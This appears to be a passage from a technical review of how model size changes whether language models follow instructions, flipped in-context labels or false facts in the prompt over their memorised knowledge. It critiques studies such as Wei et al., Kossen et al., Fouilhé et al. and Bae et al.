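The 1B model's scores also complicate the explanation that Wei and colleagues offer for the U shape. They suggest that each task contains a distractor, an easier task that the model can mistake for the real one, such as completing a famous quote. In their account, small models can do neither task and score near chance, medium-sized models do the distractor, and the largest can ignore it. This fits Memo Trap, where the 1B model scored 54.6% and so was hardly obeying the instruction. The 8B model probably scored lower because it had learned the proverbs, not because it had lost an ability that the 1B model had. The explanation doesn't fit Resisting Correction, where the 1B model scored 92.6%, far above chance, and so was already favouring the exact copy. Wei and colleagues call their hypothesis speculative and did not test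 it.

Adding one example raised the 540B model's accuracy on all three two-option tasks. On Redefine, accuracy had fallen steeply with model size, but with the example it stayed nearly flat. (An error in the first release of the contest data led an earlier version of the study to report that Redefine still declined.) The benefit grew with model size. On Memo Trap, the example raised accuracy by 1 point for the 1B model, 5 for the 8B, 13 for the 62B and 18 for the 540B. On Redefine, it lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 7 points and raised the largest model's by 25. Resisting Correction has less room for improvement, but the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 1.6 for the 1B model, about 4 for the 8B, 9 for the 62B and 13 for the 540B. So where a larger model gave less weight to an instruction alone, it could still benefit more from an example than a smaller model did.

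The original prompt for Resisting Correction already contained several examples, but none of them distinguished copying from correcting. The added example made that distinction because it was a complete solved prompt from the same set, in which the answer copied a flawed sentence without fixing it. It was therefore more likely to change a model's behaviour than another example like the originals.

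The effect of a single example also depends on which example is used. The examples added in the table came from the contest's data, which paired each prompt with a random example from the same task. When Wei and colleagues used the same handwritten example every time, the 62B model's accuracy on Memo Trap was 69.7% instead of 44.1%. The 540B model scored 65.9%, so accuracy no longer rose all the way to the largest size. McKenzie and colleagues tried up to 72 examples and found that adding more did not always remove the decline. On Memo Trap with Anthropic's base models, and on Redefine with Gopher, examples helped at every size, but accuracy still fell as models grew. On Resisting Correction, accuracy improved with the first examples and then fell with the two largest numbers of examples, and they could not explain why.

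Wei and colleagues also tried an example that included written reasoning, which led the models to reason before answering. This time the models had to write out their answers, and only exact matches counted as correct. The 540B model scored 82.5% on Memo Trap, 98.1% on Resisting Correction and 71.4% on Redefine. The 1B model scored only 0.8% on Resisting Correction, down from 96.1% when the same example had no reasoning and the model chose between two options. The comparison is unfair to the 1B model because writing out reasoning is hard for a model that small. Still, its high score on the two-option test evidently did not mean it could reliably repeat a sentence.

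### Reasoning models and newer tests

Many current models reason at length before they answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) reran nine of the contest's tasks on three such models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They varied how long each model reasoned, using requests in the prompt for Claude and built-in settings for the OpenAI models. The nine tasks included three of the strong-prior tasks but not Prompt Injection.

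All three models did better on Resisting Correction when they reasoned for longer. On Memo Trap, o3 and o4-mini also improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy once it began to reason at length, then stayed at about the same level. On Redefine, Claude improved while the OpenAI models held steady. Gema and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses that grow with training compute differ from those that grow with reasoning. Their experiment gives little evidence about size, because each curve shows one model at different reasoning lengths. A larger reasoning model might still do worse on Memo Trap than a smaller one.

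Exact copying is still not trivial for language models. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus had to copy strings of 1,000 letters, made of a short block of a's and b's that repeats with occasional random changes. As in Resisting Correction, the likely error is to replace the exceptions with the regular pattern. But a model could not have memorised the random letters, and the regular pattern comes from the prompt itself. A copying error is therefore weak evidence of a strong pretrained prior unless the tester also knows what the model would have written without the instruction.

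Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, took this precaution in a new version of Redefine. They asked 19 models questions about 15 mathematical and physical constants, first with the normal values and then after a redefinition. Some redefinitions assigned a constant a new number, and others replaced it with another constant, for example redefining π as Planck's constant. They called an answer "anchored" if the model kept giving the answer that was correct before the redefinition.

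Larger models were no more prone to anchoring on the questions most like the original task, which ask for the first digit of a constant after an assignment. On these questions, Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters never gave an anchored answer when the new values were negative or otherwise unrealistic. Larger models did give anchored answers more often on harder questions that take several steps of reasoning. After the more extreme swaps, the 8-billion-parameter Llama gave anchored answers for 3 of the 15 constants, the 70-billion model for 5 and the 405-billion model for 8. Three Mistral models showed the same pattern, with 4, 7 and 11 from smallest to largest.

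Some of this increase is expected, because a model can only give the old answer if it can work it out. With the normal values, the smallest Llama answered 8 of these harder questions correctly and the largest 11. That gap is smaller than the one in anchored answers, so ability probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The questions are also open to dispute. One asks for the surface area of the Earth after π is given a new value, and a sensible person might reply that the Earth stays the same size whatever π stands for. With only 15 constants, a few such questions could produce much of the trend.

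Answer format mattered as much as model size. When Stringli and colleagues had models choose from a list of answers instead of writing their own, the number of anchored answers on the same hard questions stayed at 3 for the smallest Llama but rose from 5 to 11 for the middle one and from 8 to 14 for the largest. They suggest that seeing the familiar value among the options triggers the model's memory of it. The contest's version of Redefine did not show the options in the prompt, so its scores do not have this bias, but they still come from the same kind of forced choice. If models could write their answers freely, the decline with size could be much smaller or absent.

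## Do larger models follow flipped labels more readily?

The strong-prior tasks usually set a single instruction against the model's memory, while flipped-label experiments use a list of worked examples. Early evidence suggested that the labels on such examples would make little difference. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 datasets, with 16 examples per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

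Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong, which amounts to flipping the labels on a task with only two. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did significantly better than with no examples. If it had learned the task from the pairing of inputs and labels, it should have done worse. Replacing the inputs with unrelated text lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the more common of two scoring methods. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing a model the possible labels, the kind of input and the format.

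### Random labels matter more to larger models

This conclusion fits small models better than large ones. Pan and colleagues compared correct and random labels on 16 datasets, using models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. With small models and few examples, the two kinds of label gave nearly the same accuracy. The gap widened with larger models and more examples, because only accuracy with correct labels improved.

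Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, point out that only one model in the original study had more than 20 billion parameters. They also argue that accuracy is too coarse a measure, because a model can become much less sure of an answer without changing it. They therefore measured the probability that open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters assigned to each label. When a model could do the task with correct labels, random labels almost always lowered the probability it assigned to the right answer.

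The effect of model size was uneven. On film reviews, random labels reduced the average log-probability of the right label by 0.42 in Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, 0.41 with 13 billion and 0.51 with 70 billion. On judging whether two medical questions mean the same thing, the reductions were 0.03, 0.04 and 0.29. But the smaller models did little or no better than guessing on that task even with correct labels, so random labels had little room to reduce their performance.

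Random labels can only show whether a model uses the pairing between inputs and labels. The wrong labels have to be consistent to test whether the model will adopt a pairing that contradicts its prior.

### Flipping the labels

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) tested flipped labels on five series of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT (trained further to follow instructions) and Codex (trained on code), and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM. They used six datasets, covering film reviews, financial news, hate speech, duplicate questions, entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and subjective versus objective sentences. They left out a seventh dataset, on question types, because it has six labels.

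Jerry Wei and colleagues put 16 examples of each label in every prompt and flipped a growing share of the labels, from none to all. Flipping half of them is equivalent to using random labels. They tested each model on 100 new inputs per dataset, with a fresh set of examples for each input, and scored the answers against the true labels. When all the labels are flipped, a score below 50% suggests that the model follows the examples more often than the usual meaning of the labels. A score of 50% is ambiguous because the model could be guessing or following the examples about half the time.

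The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% with no flipped labels to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Reversing all its original answers would have given 9.7%, so its accuracy ended about two-thirds as far below chance as it had started above. PaLM's lowest accuracy was 31%. Smaller models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and often did not drop below chance. No GPT-3 model, including the largest, and no Flan-PaLM model fell clearly below chance.

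With 100 test inputs per dataset, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, or about 2 points when averaged over six datasets. Scores of 22.5% and 31% are therefore well below chance, but small differences between models mean little. Models also sometimes gave an answer that was not one of the labels, such as answering a question instead of judging whether it was a duplicate. These answers count as wrong, so they lower the score even when the model isn't following the flipped labels. Small models gave them more often, which would make them appear to follow flipped labels more than they did, the opposite of the reported trend.

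The trend was clear for many model series on financial news, entailment and hate speech, but it did not appear on every dataset. When the task was to classify sentences as subjective or objective, accuracy dropped in models of every size, so small models do not ignore flipped labels on all tasks. Jerry Wei and colleagues could not explain this result. Perhaps models associate the words "subjective" and "objective" only weakly with particular sentences, which would leave less of a prior to override.

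### Labels without a meaning

A small model might fail to follow flipped labels because it cannot learn the pairing between inputs and labels from the examples, or because it learns the pairing but the usual meaning of the label words outweighs it. Jerry Wei and colleagues help separate these explanations in a second experiment that uses unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar". The model still has to learn a pairing, but the labels have no contrary meaning to overcome.

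Small models lost more accuracy than large ones when meaningless labels replaced the original ones. Larger models also gained more from additional examples. On the harder datasets, only large models succeeded. With eight examples of each label, PaLM stayed near chance on entailment at 8 and 62 billion parameters but did well at 540 billion. On hate speech, its accuracy rose sharply between 8 and 62 billion. So larger models probably follow flipped labels more readily partly because they are better at learning which inputs go with which labels, an ability that would help even without a prior to override.

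On easier tasks, though, fairly small models learned the pairing well. The InstructGPT model text-curie-001 labelled 94% of film reviews correctly with "foo" and "bar". With flipped labels, the share of its answers that matched the examples was 74 points lower, at about 20%. The two prompts require almost the same learning, because a model that can tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones only has to work out which label goes with which. The examples evidently provided enough evidence when the prior log-odds were near zero, but not when the meaning of the words made them strongly negative.

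Jerry Wei and colleagues found that this gap between unrelated and flipped labels was largest for medium-sized models. The smallest models often could not learn either pairing, and the largest could learn both. A medium-sized model can therefore learn more from examples than a small one without following flipped labels any more readily.

Words in the prompt other than the labels can also lead a model to use its prior. Most of these experiments introduced each example with the neutral words "Input" and "Output". When Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced these with descriptive words such as "Review" and "Sentiment", keeping "foo" and "bar" as the labels, the smallest Codex model got worse on all three datasets they tried, while the largest was hardly affected.

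Kossen and colleagues removed the prior more thoroughly by using a task that could not have been in any model's pretraining data. They gave models private messages between two of the study's authors and asked who had written each one. All three LLaMA-2 models did better than guessing, and accuracy improved with size. So even the smallest model could learn a new pairing from examples, although it had no reason to prefer a different pairing in this task.

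### How much of the trend comes from size?

Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override the meaning of labels emerges in large models. Their evidence that size matters is less direct than this suggests. They class every GPT-3 model as "small", including davinci, which has about 175 billion parameters, because none scored below chance on flipped labels. A behaviour used to class models as small can't also be evidence that small models behave that way.

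Davinci may have failed more because it lacked ability than because of its prior. It scored at chance on duplicate questions and entailment even with correct labels, and a model that cannot tell two classes apart cannot reliably reverse them. To score below 50%, a model must both be able to do the task and tend to follow the flipped labels, so an improvement in either one can look like an effect of size on the balance between prior and evidence.

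The results for text-davinci-002 and the largest Codex model are hard to attribute to size, because the models' sizes are unknown and the InstructGPT and Codex series were trained differently from GPT-3. The difference between davinci and text-davinci-002 could come entirely from training.

PaLM is the only series in the study that isolates size in base models. Its results support the trend on flipped and unrelated labels, but not on a more artificial test in which Jerry Wei and colleagues gave models lists of numbers labelled according to whether a hidden weighted sum exceeded a threshold. All three PaLM models could do this with lists of up to eight numbers, and the largest did no better than the others. The largest Codex model managed lists of up to 64, while the smaller ones were close to guessing at 16. Wei and colleagues infer that something other than size must explain the difference.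 They could not test PaLM on longer lists, where the largest model might have done better, because the prompts would have been too long.

Pan and colleagues' results also cast doubt on grouping davinci with the small models. In their experiments, it learned to use digits as labels and, with 16 examples, was as accurate as it was with ordinary labels. In Jerry Wei and colleagues' experiments, its accuracy fell unusually far on many datasets when the labels were "foo" and "bar". Different datasets, prompts or label words could explain the difference. A model can also match its usual accuracy more easily on a hard dataset, where that accuracy is low. Pan and colleagues did find the same broad trend with size in LLaMA and in Meta's older OPT series, though the trend was weaker on entailment than on sentiment.

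### Can small models flip their labels?

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning: Why Small LLMs Cannot Flip Their Labels* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using up to eight examples. Its main evidence for the claim in its title is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task.

Krishna Kumar's override rate is zero by definition, because an answer counts as an override only when it matches both the true label and the flipped one. For a favourable review, the true label is "POS" and the flipped label is "NEG", so no answer can match both. The tasks with three or four labels have the same problem, because the flipping procedure changes every label to a different one. A model would therefore score zero whether it followed every flipped label or ignored them all.

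The study's accuracy figures are more informative. The table gives the percentage of film reviews each model labelled correctly, judged by the true labels, after a prompt containing examples with either correct or flipped labels. All the models except the last are instruction-tuned.

| Model | 8 correct | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 84.2 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
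| Gemma 3, 4B | 90.7 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 93.1 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 90.7 | 76.1 | 71.7 | 68.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 92.5 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, base | 91.9 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |

With eight flipped examples, the base Llama model partially followed them, choosing the flipped label in nearly 63% of its valid answers. It did so with a quarter as many examples as Jerry Wei and colleagues used, and despite an instruction to classify each review as "POS" or "NEG", which supports the ordinary meaning of the labels. Accuracy was still falling steeply between four and eight examples, so the experiment may have stopped just before more models began choosing the flipped label most of the time.

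Google's three Gemma models show no steady trend with size. Compared with eight correct examples, eight flipped ones lowered accuracy by 17 points at 1 billion parameters, 9 at 4 billion and 30 at 12 billion. On IMDB, a second set of film reviews, the drops were 24, 11 and 38 points.

In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) report that even models near 1 billion parameters can learn flipped labels. They tested seven such models, including some built on alternatives to the transformer, with flipped labels in the examples, and scored the answers against the flipped labels. All seven models were more accurate with examples than without, and accuracy tended to keep rising with more examples.

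Wang and colleagues show that flipped examples change the answers of very small models, but their measure of gain does not establish that these models came to favour the flipped labels. Suppose that, on a two-label task with no examples, a model gets 80% of answers right by the ordinary labels and therefore 20% by the flipped labels. If the flipped examples only make it guess at random, its score by the flipped labels rises to 50%, a gain of 30 points, even though it has not learned the new pairing.

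Examples that all have the same label can make small models give wrong answers much more easily. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight examples labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models answered correctly at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% after examples with balanced labels. One model with 8 billion parameters got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and none right when all eight were.

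These models can therefore contradict the meaning of the input, but they need only repeat one word to do so. Repeating one word doesn't work with a balanced flipped-label prompt, because both labels appear equally often and the right one depends on the review. Liu reports that the larger models were more affected. But five of the six models scored 0% or 1%, which is too similar to show a trend, and the largest model had a bigger drop because its accuracy with balanced labels was higher. The claim about size also depends on a single model with 8 billion parameters.

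In a related test, the eight labels were a mixture of five nonsense words. Models gave those words a combined probability of 42% to 67% and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu considers this incompatible with Bayesian inference, arguing that varied nonsense should be uninformative and should leave the model with its ordinary answer. But after eight nonsense labels in a row, a Bayesian would also expect the ninth to be nonsense.

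### How much of the prior remains

A model can choose the flipped label more often than not without being very confident in it. Kossen and colleagues measured models' confidence as they added examples until the prompt was full. Flipped-label accuracy was better than guessing across the models they studied, which they say contradicts Jerry Wei and colleagues' claim that small models do not change their predictions. But the models remained less confident with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, and their confidence levelled off before the gap closed. Meaningless labels such as A and B were easier to learn than flipped labels but harder than ordinary ones.

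The remaining gap shrank with model size on film reviews but grew on news topics. Kossen and colleagues measured uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when a model gives one label all the probability. On film reviews, entropy remained higher with flipped labels than with ordinary labels, by 0.52 in the smallest LLaMA-2 model, 0.48 in the middle one and 0.17 in the largest. On news topics, the corresponding differences were 0.75, 0.95 and 1.00. A larger gap need not mean a stronger prior, because entropy can rise further when a model is more certain with ordinary labels.

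Kossen and colleagues tried telling the models about the flip by adding instructions such as "negative means positive and positive means negative" before the examples. The instructions sometimes helped when there were few examples, but they made no difference when there were many, and accuracy levelled off as before. Their effect was surprisingly weak for the largest LLaMA-2 model.

The order of the examples also mattered. In another experiment, Kossen and colleagues switched from ordinary to flipped labels partway through the prompt, or the reverse. After equal numbers of each, models leaned towards the more recent labelling. The same examples can therefore have different effects when their order changes, so the number of examples is only a rough measure of the evidence.

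Kossen and colleagues interpret the levelling off as a permanent effect of pretraining, but it could also reflect the prompt lengths available at the time. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) tested flipped labels on financial news with far longer prompts. Liu cites it as showing that many examples can overcome a model's biases, while Krishna Kumar cites it as showing that smaller models struggle even with hundreds of examples. They could both be right if larger models need fewer examples to start following flipped labels. Bigelow and colleagues used the same kind of task and found that a model needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped labels than to adopt a new personality.

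### Separating the two influences

Most of these studies measure only whether a model ends up following the examples or the word meanings. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) separates the two influences in Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It measures a model's preference as the log-probability of the label that the examples call for minus that of the other label, then splits this preference into a part that follows the examples and a part that follows the word meanings.

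The pull of word meaning and the pull of the examples both grew with model size, but the pull of the examples grew faster. Word meaning had 1.03 times as strong a pull as the examples in the smallest model and 0.73 times as strong a pull in the largest. The largest model therefore followed flipped labels more readily, with the net preference for the flipped label rising from −0.03 (almost exactly even odds) to +1.05 (nearly 3 to 1). Gao and Gao found this within a range of sizes where Jerry Wei and colleagues had found little tendency to follow flipped labels, so the size at which a model crosses over evidently varies between model series.

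## When a prompt contradicts a known fact, which do larger models follow?

One false sentence in a prompt is enough to contradict a memorised fact, whereas a model needs worked examples to detect that a label has been flipped to conflict with a word's meaning. The standard prompt is "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". A model that answers "London" follows the context, and one that answers "Warsaw" follows its memory. Larger models usually give the memorised answer more often than smaller ones, but the trend varies with the kind of fact, and changes elsewhere in the prompt can remove it.

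### Early experiments

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by editing passages. They replaced the answer to a question with another name, date or number of the same type, so that a passage about the First World War stated that the United States had declared war on Taiwan. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, and then calculated

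memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

In Google's T5 models, the ratio rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion, both on questions from the models' training set and on new questions whose answers also appeared in that set.

The answers that models recalled in this experiment came largely from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Longpre and colleagues had first fine-tuned the models on questions paired with passages. In their standard model, the ratio was 27% on new questions whose answers had appeared in fine-tuning and 1.5% on those whose answers had not. A search system had picked the fine-tuning passages, and many lacked the answer, so the training rewarded memorising. When every passage used in fine-tuning contained the answer, the ratio fell. The experiment is good evidence that larger models memorise more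 of their fine-tuning data, but weaker evidence about pretraining.

More text supporting the false answer also lowered the memorisation ratio. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) used a model that reads several passages at once and edited all of them to give the same false answer. The ratio stayed below 3.6% on one set of questions and below 8.5% on another.

The Poland prompt comes from Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. They paired every country with the capitals of other countries to make 62,992 prompts, and tested ten Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often. This increase appeared first for countries that appear often in the training text, then for rarer ones as models grew.

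Yu and colleagues also made Pythia-1.4B follow the prompt more often by reversing the contribution of a single attention head (a component that carries information between tokens). The model then gave the city from the prompt 86% of the time, up from 26%, and the memorised capital 4% of the time, down from 43%. The same change did not work on a broader set of facts.

### Thirty-one models and six kinds of fact

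Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment in 2026 on 31 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and added five other kinds of fact. For each kind, they calculated the rank correlation between a model's size and its share of memorised answers. The correlation is +1 if the share always rises with size, and −1 if it always falls.

| Kind of fact | Prompts | Memorised answers (average) | Correlation with size |
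|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 47,299 | 30% | +0.48 |
| Official language | 193 | 58% | +0.43 |
| Athlete's sport | 532 | 22% | +0.80 |
| Author of a book | 500 | 18% | +0.81 |
| Company headquarters | 500 | 7% | +0.77 |
| Company founder | 203 | 7% | +0.81 |

All six correlations are positive and statistically significant, but the 31 models are not independent tests. Many are versions of the same model at different stages of training, and the later stages shift the balance in different directions in different families. The biggest models also tend to have trained on far more text. Every Pythia model trained on 300 billion tokens, whereas Alibaba's Qwen3 models reportedly trained on 36 trillion.

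Within model families, the trend is less regular. It is strongest in the Qwen3 base models, where the correlation averages +0.85 over the six kinds of fact. In Pythia the average is +0.50, but larger models tended to give fewer memorised answers about company headquarters (a correlation of −0.56). In the tuned Qwen3 models, the correlation on capitals is only +0.14.

The Pythia results on capitals are the cleanest test of size because those models share their training data. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the memorised capital was more probable than the one given in the prompt on 4% of prompts at 160 million parameters, 16% at 1 billion, 53% at 1.4 billion and 71% at 2.8 billion. The share then fell to 46% at 6.9 billion and 49% at 12 billion. The largest model Yu and colleagues tested was the 2.8-billion-parameter one, where the share peaked, so a study that stopped there would overestimate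 how far the trend continues.

### Small models often have nothing to override

A model can repeat a false statement because it never learned the true one, as with the book authors that small Pythia and GPT-2 models could not name. To check for this, Fouilhé and colleagues had each model complete sentences such as "The capital of Poland is" with no false statement before them. Recall rose with size, from 13% to 53% across the Pythia models and from 28% to 64% across the Qwen3 base models.

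This probably accounts for part of the size trend. The correlations are weakest for capitals and official languages, and models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of those facts. The correlations are strongest for authors and founders, which small models mostly did not know. A fairer comparison would count only the facts that each model can recall unaided. Longpre and colleagues' filter does not ensure this, because a model could have read the correct answer in the original passage.

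A model that fails to recall a fact can still have a prior about it. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked only which of two answers was more probable, even small models preferred the true one to a random alternative at least half the time on every kind of fact. However, a single sentence in the prompt can easily overcome a preference that weak.

Another of their tests suggests that the smallest models were mostly copying. They changed the statement to "The capital of Poland is not London", which gives a reader no reason to answer "London". Pythia-160M preferred the city in the prompt on 96% of the original prompts and 97% of the negated ones. In Pythia-12B, the share fell from 51% to 9%. The small model responded to the city name, while the large one responded to what the sentence stated. By that standard, the larger model made better use of its context, even though it preferred the false capital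 less often on the original prompts.

### Common facts and rare facts

If larger models resist false statements because they have stronger memories, resistance should be greatest for facts that appear often in training. Yu and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia by counting how often the training text mentions each country. Most developers do not release their training text, so Fouilhé and colleagues instead used the frequency of country names in a general collection of web pages, encyclopedia articles and news. In Pythia-12B, the share of memorised answers rose from 11% for the rarest tenth of countries to 75% for the most common tenth. Seventeen of the 31 models showed a clear effect, which they defined as a correlation of at least 0.3 and a gap of at least 5 percentage points between the rarest and most common tenths.

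The tuned Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters did not show the effect. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on so much text may firmly store facts about even rarely mentioned countries, or that general word frequency may be a poor guide to what Qwen3 trained on. A simpler explanation for the 14-billion model is that it gave memorised answers on fewer than 3% of prompts in every group, which left almost no variation to explain. That explanation does not fit the 32-billion model, which gave memorised answers on 9% to 16% of prompts, or the 14-billion base model, which gave them on 20% to 32% with no upward trend.

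How often the false answer appears in the training data also matters, but studies disagree on the direction of the effect. Yu and colleagues found that models adopted obscure capitals such as Palikir more readily than famous ones such as Beijing. Longpre and colleagues found the opposite for people, with models more likely to accept a famous substitute on questions close to their training data. The results may differ because Beijing is already the capital of another country, so the false sentence contradicts two facts, whereas a famous person could plausibly be the answer to many questions.

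### Wording and supporting text

Rewording only the question can reverse a model's behaviour. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement and replaced the question with one of four unfinished sentences, including "The capital of Poland is" and "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The largest effect across all 31 models was 95 percentage points; the abstract gives 80, which matches a test on Pythia alone. The tuned Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters never gave the memorised capital in the question-and-answer format, but gave it 95% of the time when the sentence began with "Of course".

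The wording of a prompt is also evidence about what kind of text it is. "Of course" suggests that the writer is about to state common knowledge, while a question right after a statement resembles a reading exercise. Larger Pythia models were more sensitive to wording. The gap between the most and least favourable wordings grew from 23 points at 160 million parameters to 90 at 12 billion. A ranking of models by how much they rely on what they learned in pretraining can therefore depend on the researcher's choice of wording.

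Adding support for the false claim has a more consistent effect. All 31 models followed the context more often when Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the bare statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. The table shows the percentage of the Qwen3 base models' answers that matched the context, across all six kinds of fact.

| Qwen3 base model | False statement | Supporting passage |
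|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 89 | 95 |
| 1.7B | 77 | 96 |
| 4B | 61 | 95 |
| 8B | 39 | 97 |
| 14B | 40 | 96 |

When a single sentence contradicted a known fact, the larger models followed it less than half as often as the smallest model did. When a full passage supported the contradicting claim, the larger models had more room to improve, and they ended up following the context about as often as the small ones.

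The supporting passage may work partly through its length or layout. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that matched the context from 29% to 93%. Outside Pythia, the same text had mixed effects and lowered the share by as much as 39 points, so length alone does not explain why the supporting passage raised it in every model. Stating the false capital twice instead of once brought the share to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model, although the second sentence added no new information.

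However, attributing a false statement to an authority can make a model less likely to follow it. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's Llama 3 models on prompts that either plainly stated a false capital for a country or said that the country's president had announced it. The 1-billion-parameter model followed the plain statement 48% of the time and the president's announcement only 17%. The plain statement has almost the same wording as the question, which may make the false answer easier to copy.

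### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

Counting answers, like measuring accuracy, is coarse. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, therefore measure the change in the probabilities of all possible answers. For a context c and a question q about a particular entity, such as a country or a person, the persuasion score is

persuasion(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) × log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

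The sum is over the possible answers a, and it equals the KL divergence between the answer probabilities with the context and the baseline probabilities. The score is zero if the context doesn't change the probabilities. If a context changes them from 90% for "Warsaw" and 10% for "London" to 20% and 80%, the score is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1) = 1.36.

The susceptibility score averages this over contexts:

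susceptibility(q) = Σ_c p(c) × persuasion(c, q)

It measures how easily contexts in general sway the model's answer about that entity. The baseline p(a | q) is the model's average answer over the sampled contexts, not its answer with no context.

Du and colleagues computed both scores in six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested 122 kinds of fact, each with 50 real and 50 invented entities, and wrote 600 contexts per kind of fact, six of which mention any given entity. As models grew, contexts that mention the entity in the question became more persuasive relative to contexts that do not, and real entities became less susceptible relative to invented ones. The smallest model showed no significant difference between real and invented entities. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, that difference was significant for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open-ended questions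 and for 61 with yes-or-no questions.

Within one series of models trained on the same data, larger models distinguished more sharply between relevant and irrelevant text, and between familiar real entities and invented ones. This fits the idea that size strengthens both the prior and the use of evidence, but does not directly prove it, because each trend only measures a gap. The gap between relevant and irrelevant text could widen only because irrelevant text lost influence, and the gap between real and invented entities could widen only because answers about invented ones became easier to sway.

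The two comparisons also involve different contexts. Only six of the 600 contexts mention a given entity, so the other 594 largely determine its susceptibility score. A low score for Slovenia mostly means that statements about other countries do not affect the model's answer about Slovenia. That is useful, but it differs from resisting a false statement about Slovenia itself.

The scores also do not separate the prior log-odds from the evidence weight. In the example above, the context multiplied the odds of "London" by 36. The same factor would give a persuasion score of 0.57 if the baseline odds were even, but only 0.09 if the baseline probability of "London" were 0.1%. A familiar fact can therefore have a low score because of its strong prior, even if the context moves the log-odds as much as it would for an obscure fact.

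*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) points out that the persuasion score also doesn't show which answer a context made more likely. A context that makes a model more certain of "Warsaw" can score as highly as one that moves it towards "London". The paper proposes a targeted score, which in its simplest form is the change in the probability of one chosen answer.

### The trend reverses in computer code

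Bae and colleagues compared facts with programming, using Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They recorded each model's answer without a conflict, then wrote a statement that contradicted it. For programming, they asked for a Python program, then told the model that a function it had used no longer existed. The model counted as following the prompt if its new program didn't use that function. The table gives the percentage of responses that followed the prompt. For the two kinds of fact, it uses the plainest form of the false statement.

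| Task | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 47.7 | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| Olympic gold medallists | 100.0 | 95.2 | 76.7 |
| Program with a function removed | 5.1 | 15.6 | 17.4 |

The figures for capitals and medallists both fall as models get larger, but they start from very different levels, as one would expect if models know capitals much better than Olympic results. Only some of the decline on medallists came from memory. When the largest model did not accept the false winner, it gave a new name more often than it repeated its earlier answer.

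In code, larger models followed the prompt more. They also did so when Bae and colleagues declared an operator such as the plus sign obsolete or offered a replacement for the missing function. Bae and colleagues write in their summary that larger models rely more on memory in code too, but their figures show the opposite. One reason may be that following the prompt is harder in code. Accepting that London is the capital of Poland only requires copying a word, whereas avoiding a function requires knowing another way to write the program. The increase with size may therefore reflect programming skill as much as the weight given to the prompt. Even the largest model still used the function in 83% of its programs.

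This result is consistent with the earlier test in which larger models handled swapped Python functions worse. A swap requires a model to write a familiar name where it normally never appears, but when a function is removed, the model can still write ordinary code that avoids the name.

### What is the right answer when the prompt is false?

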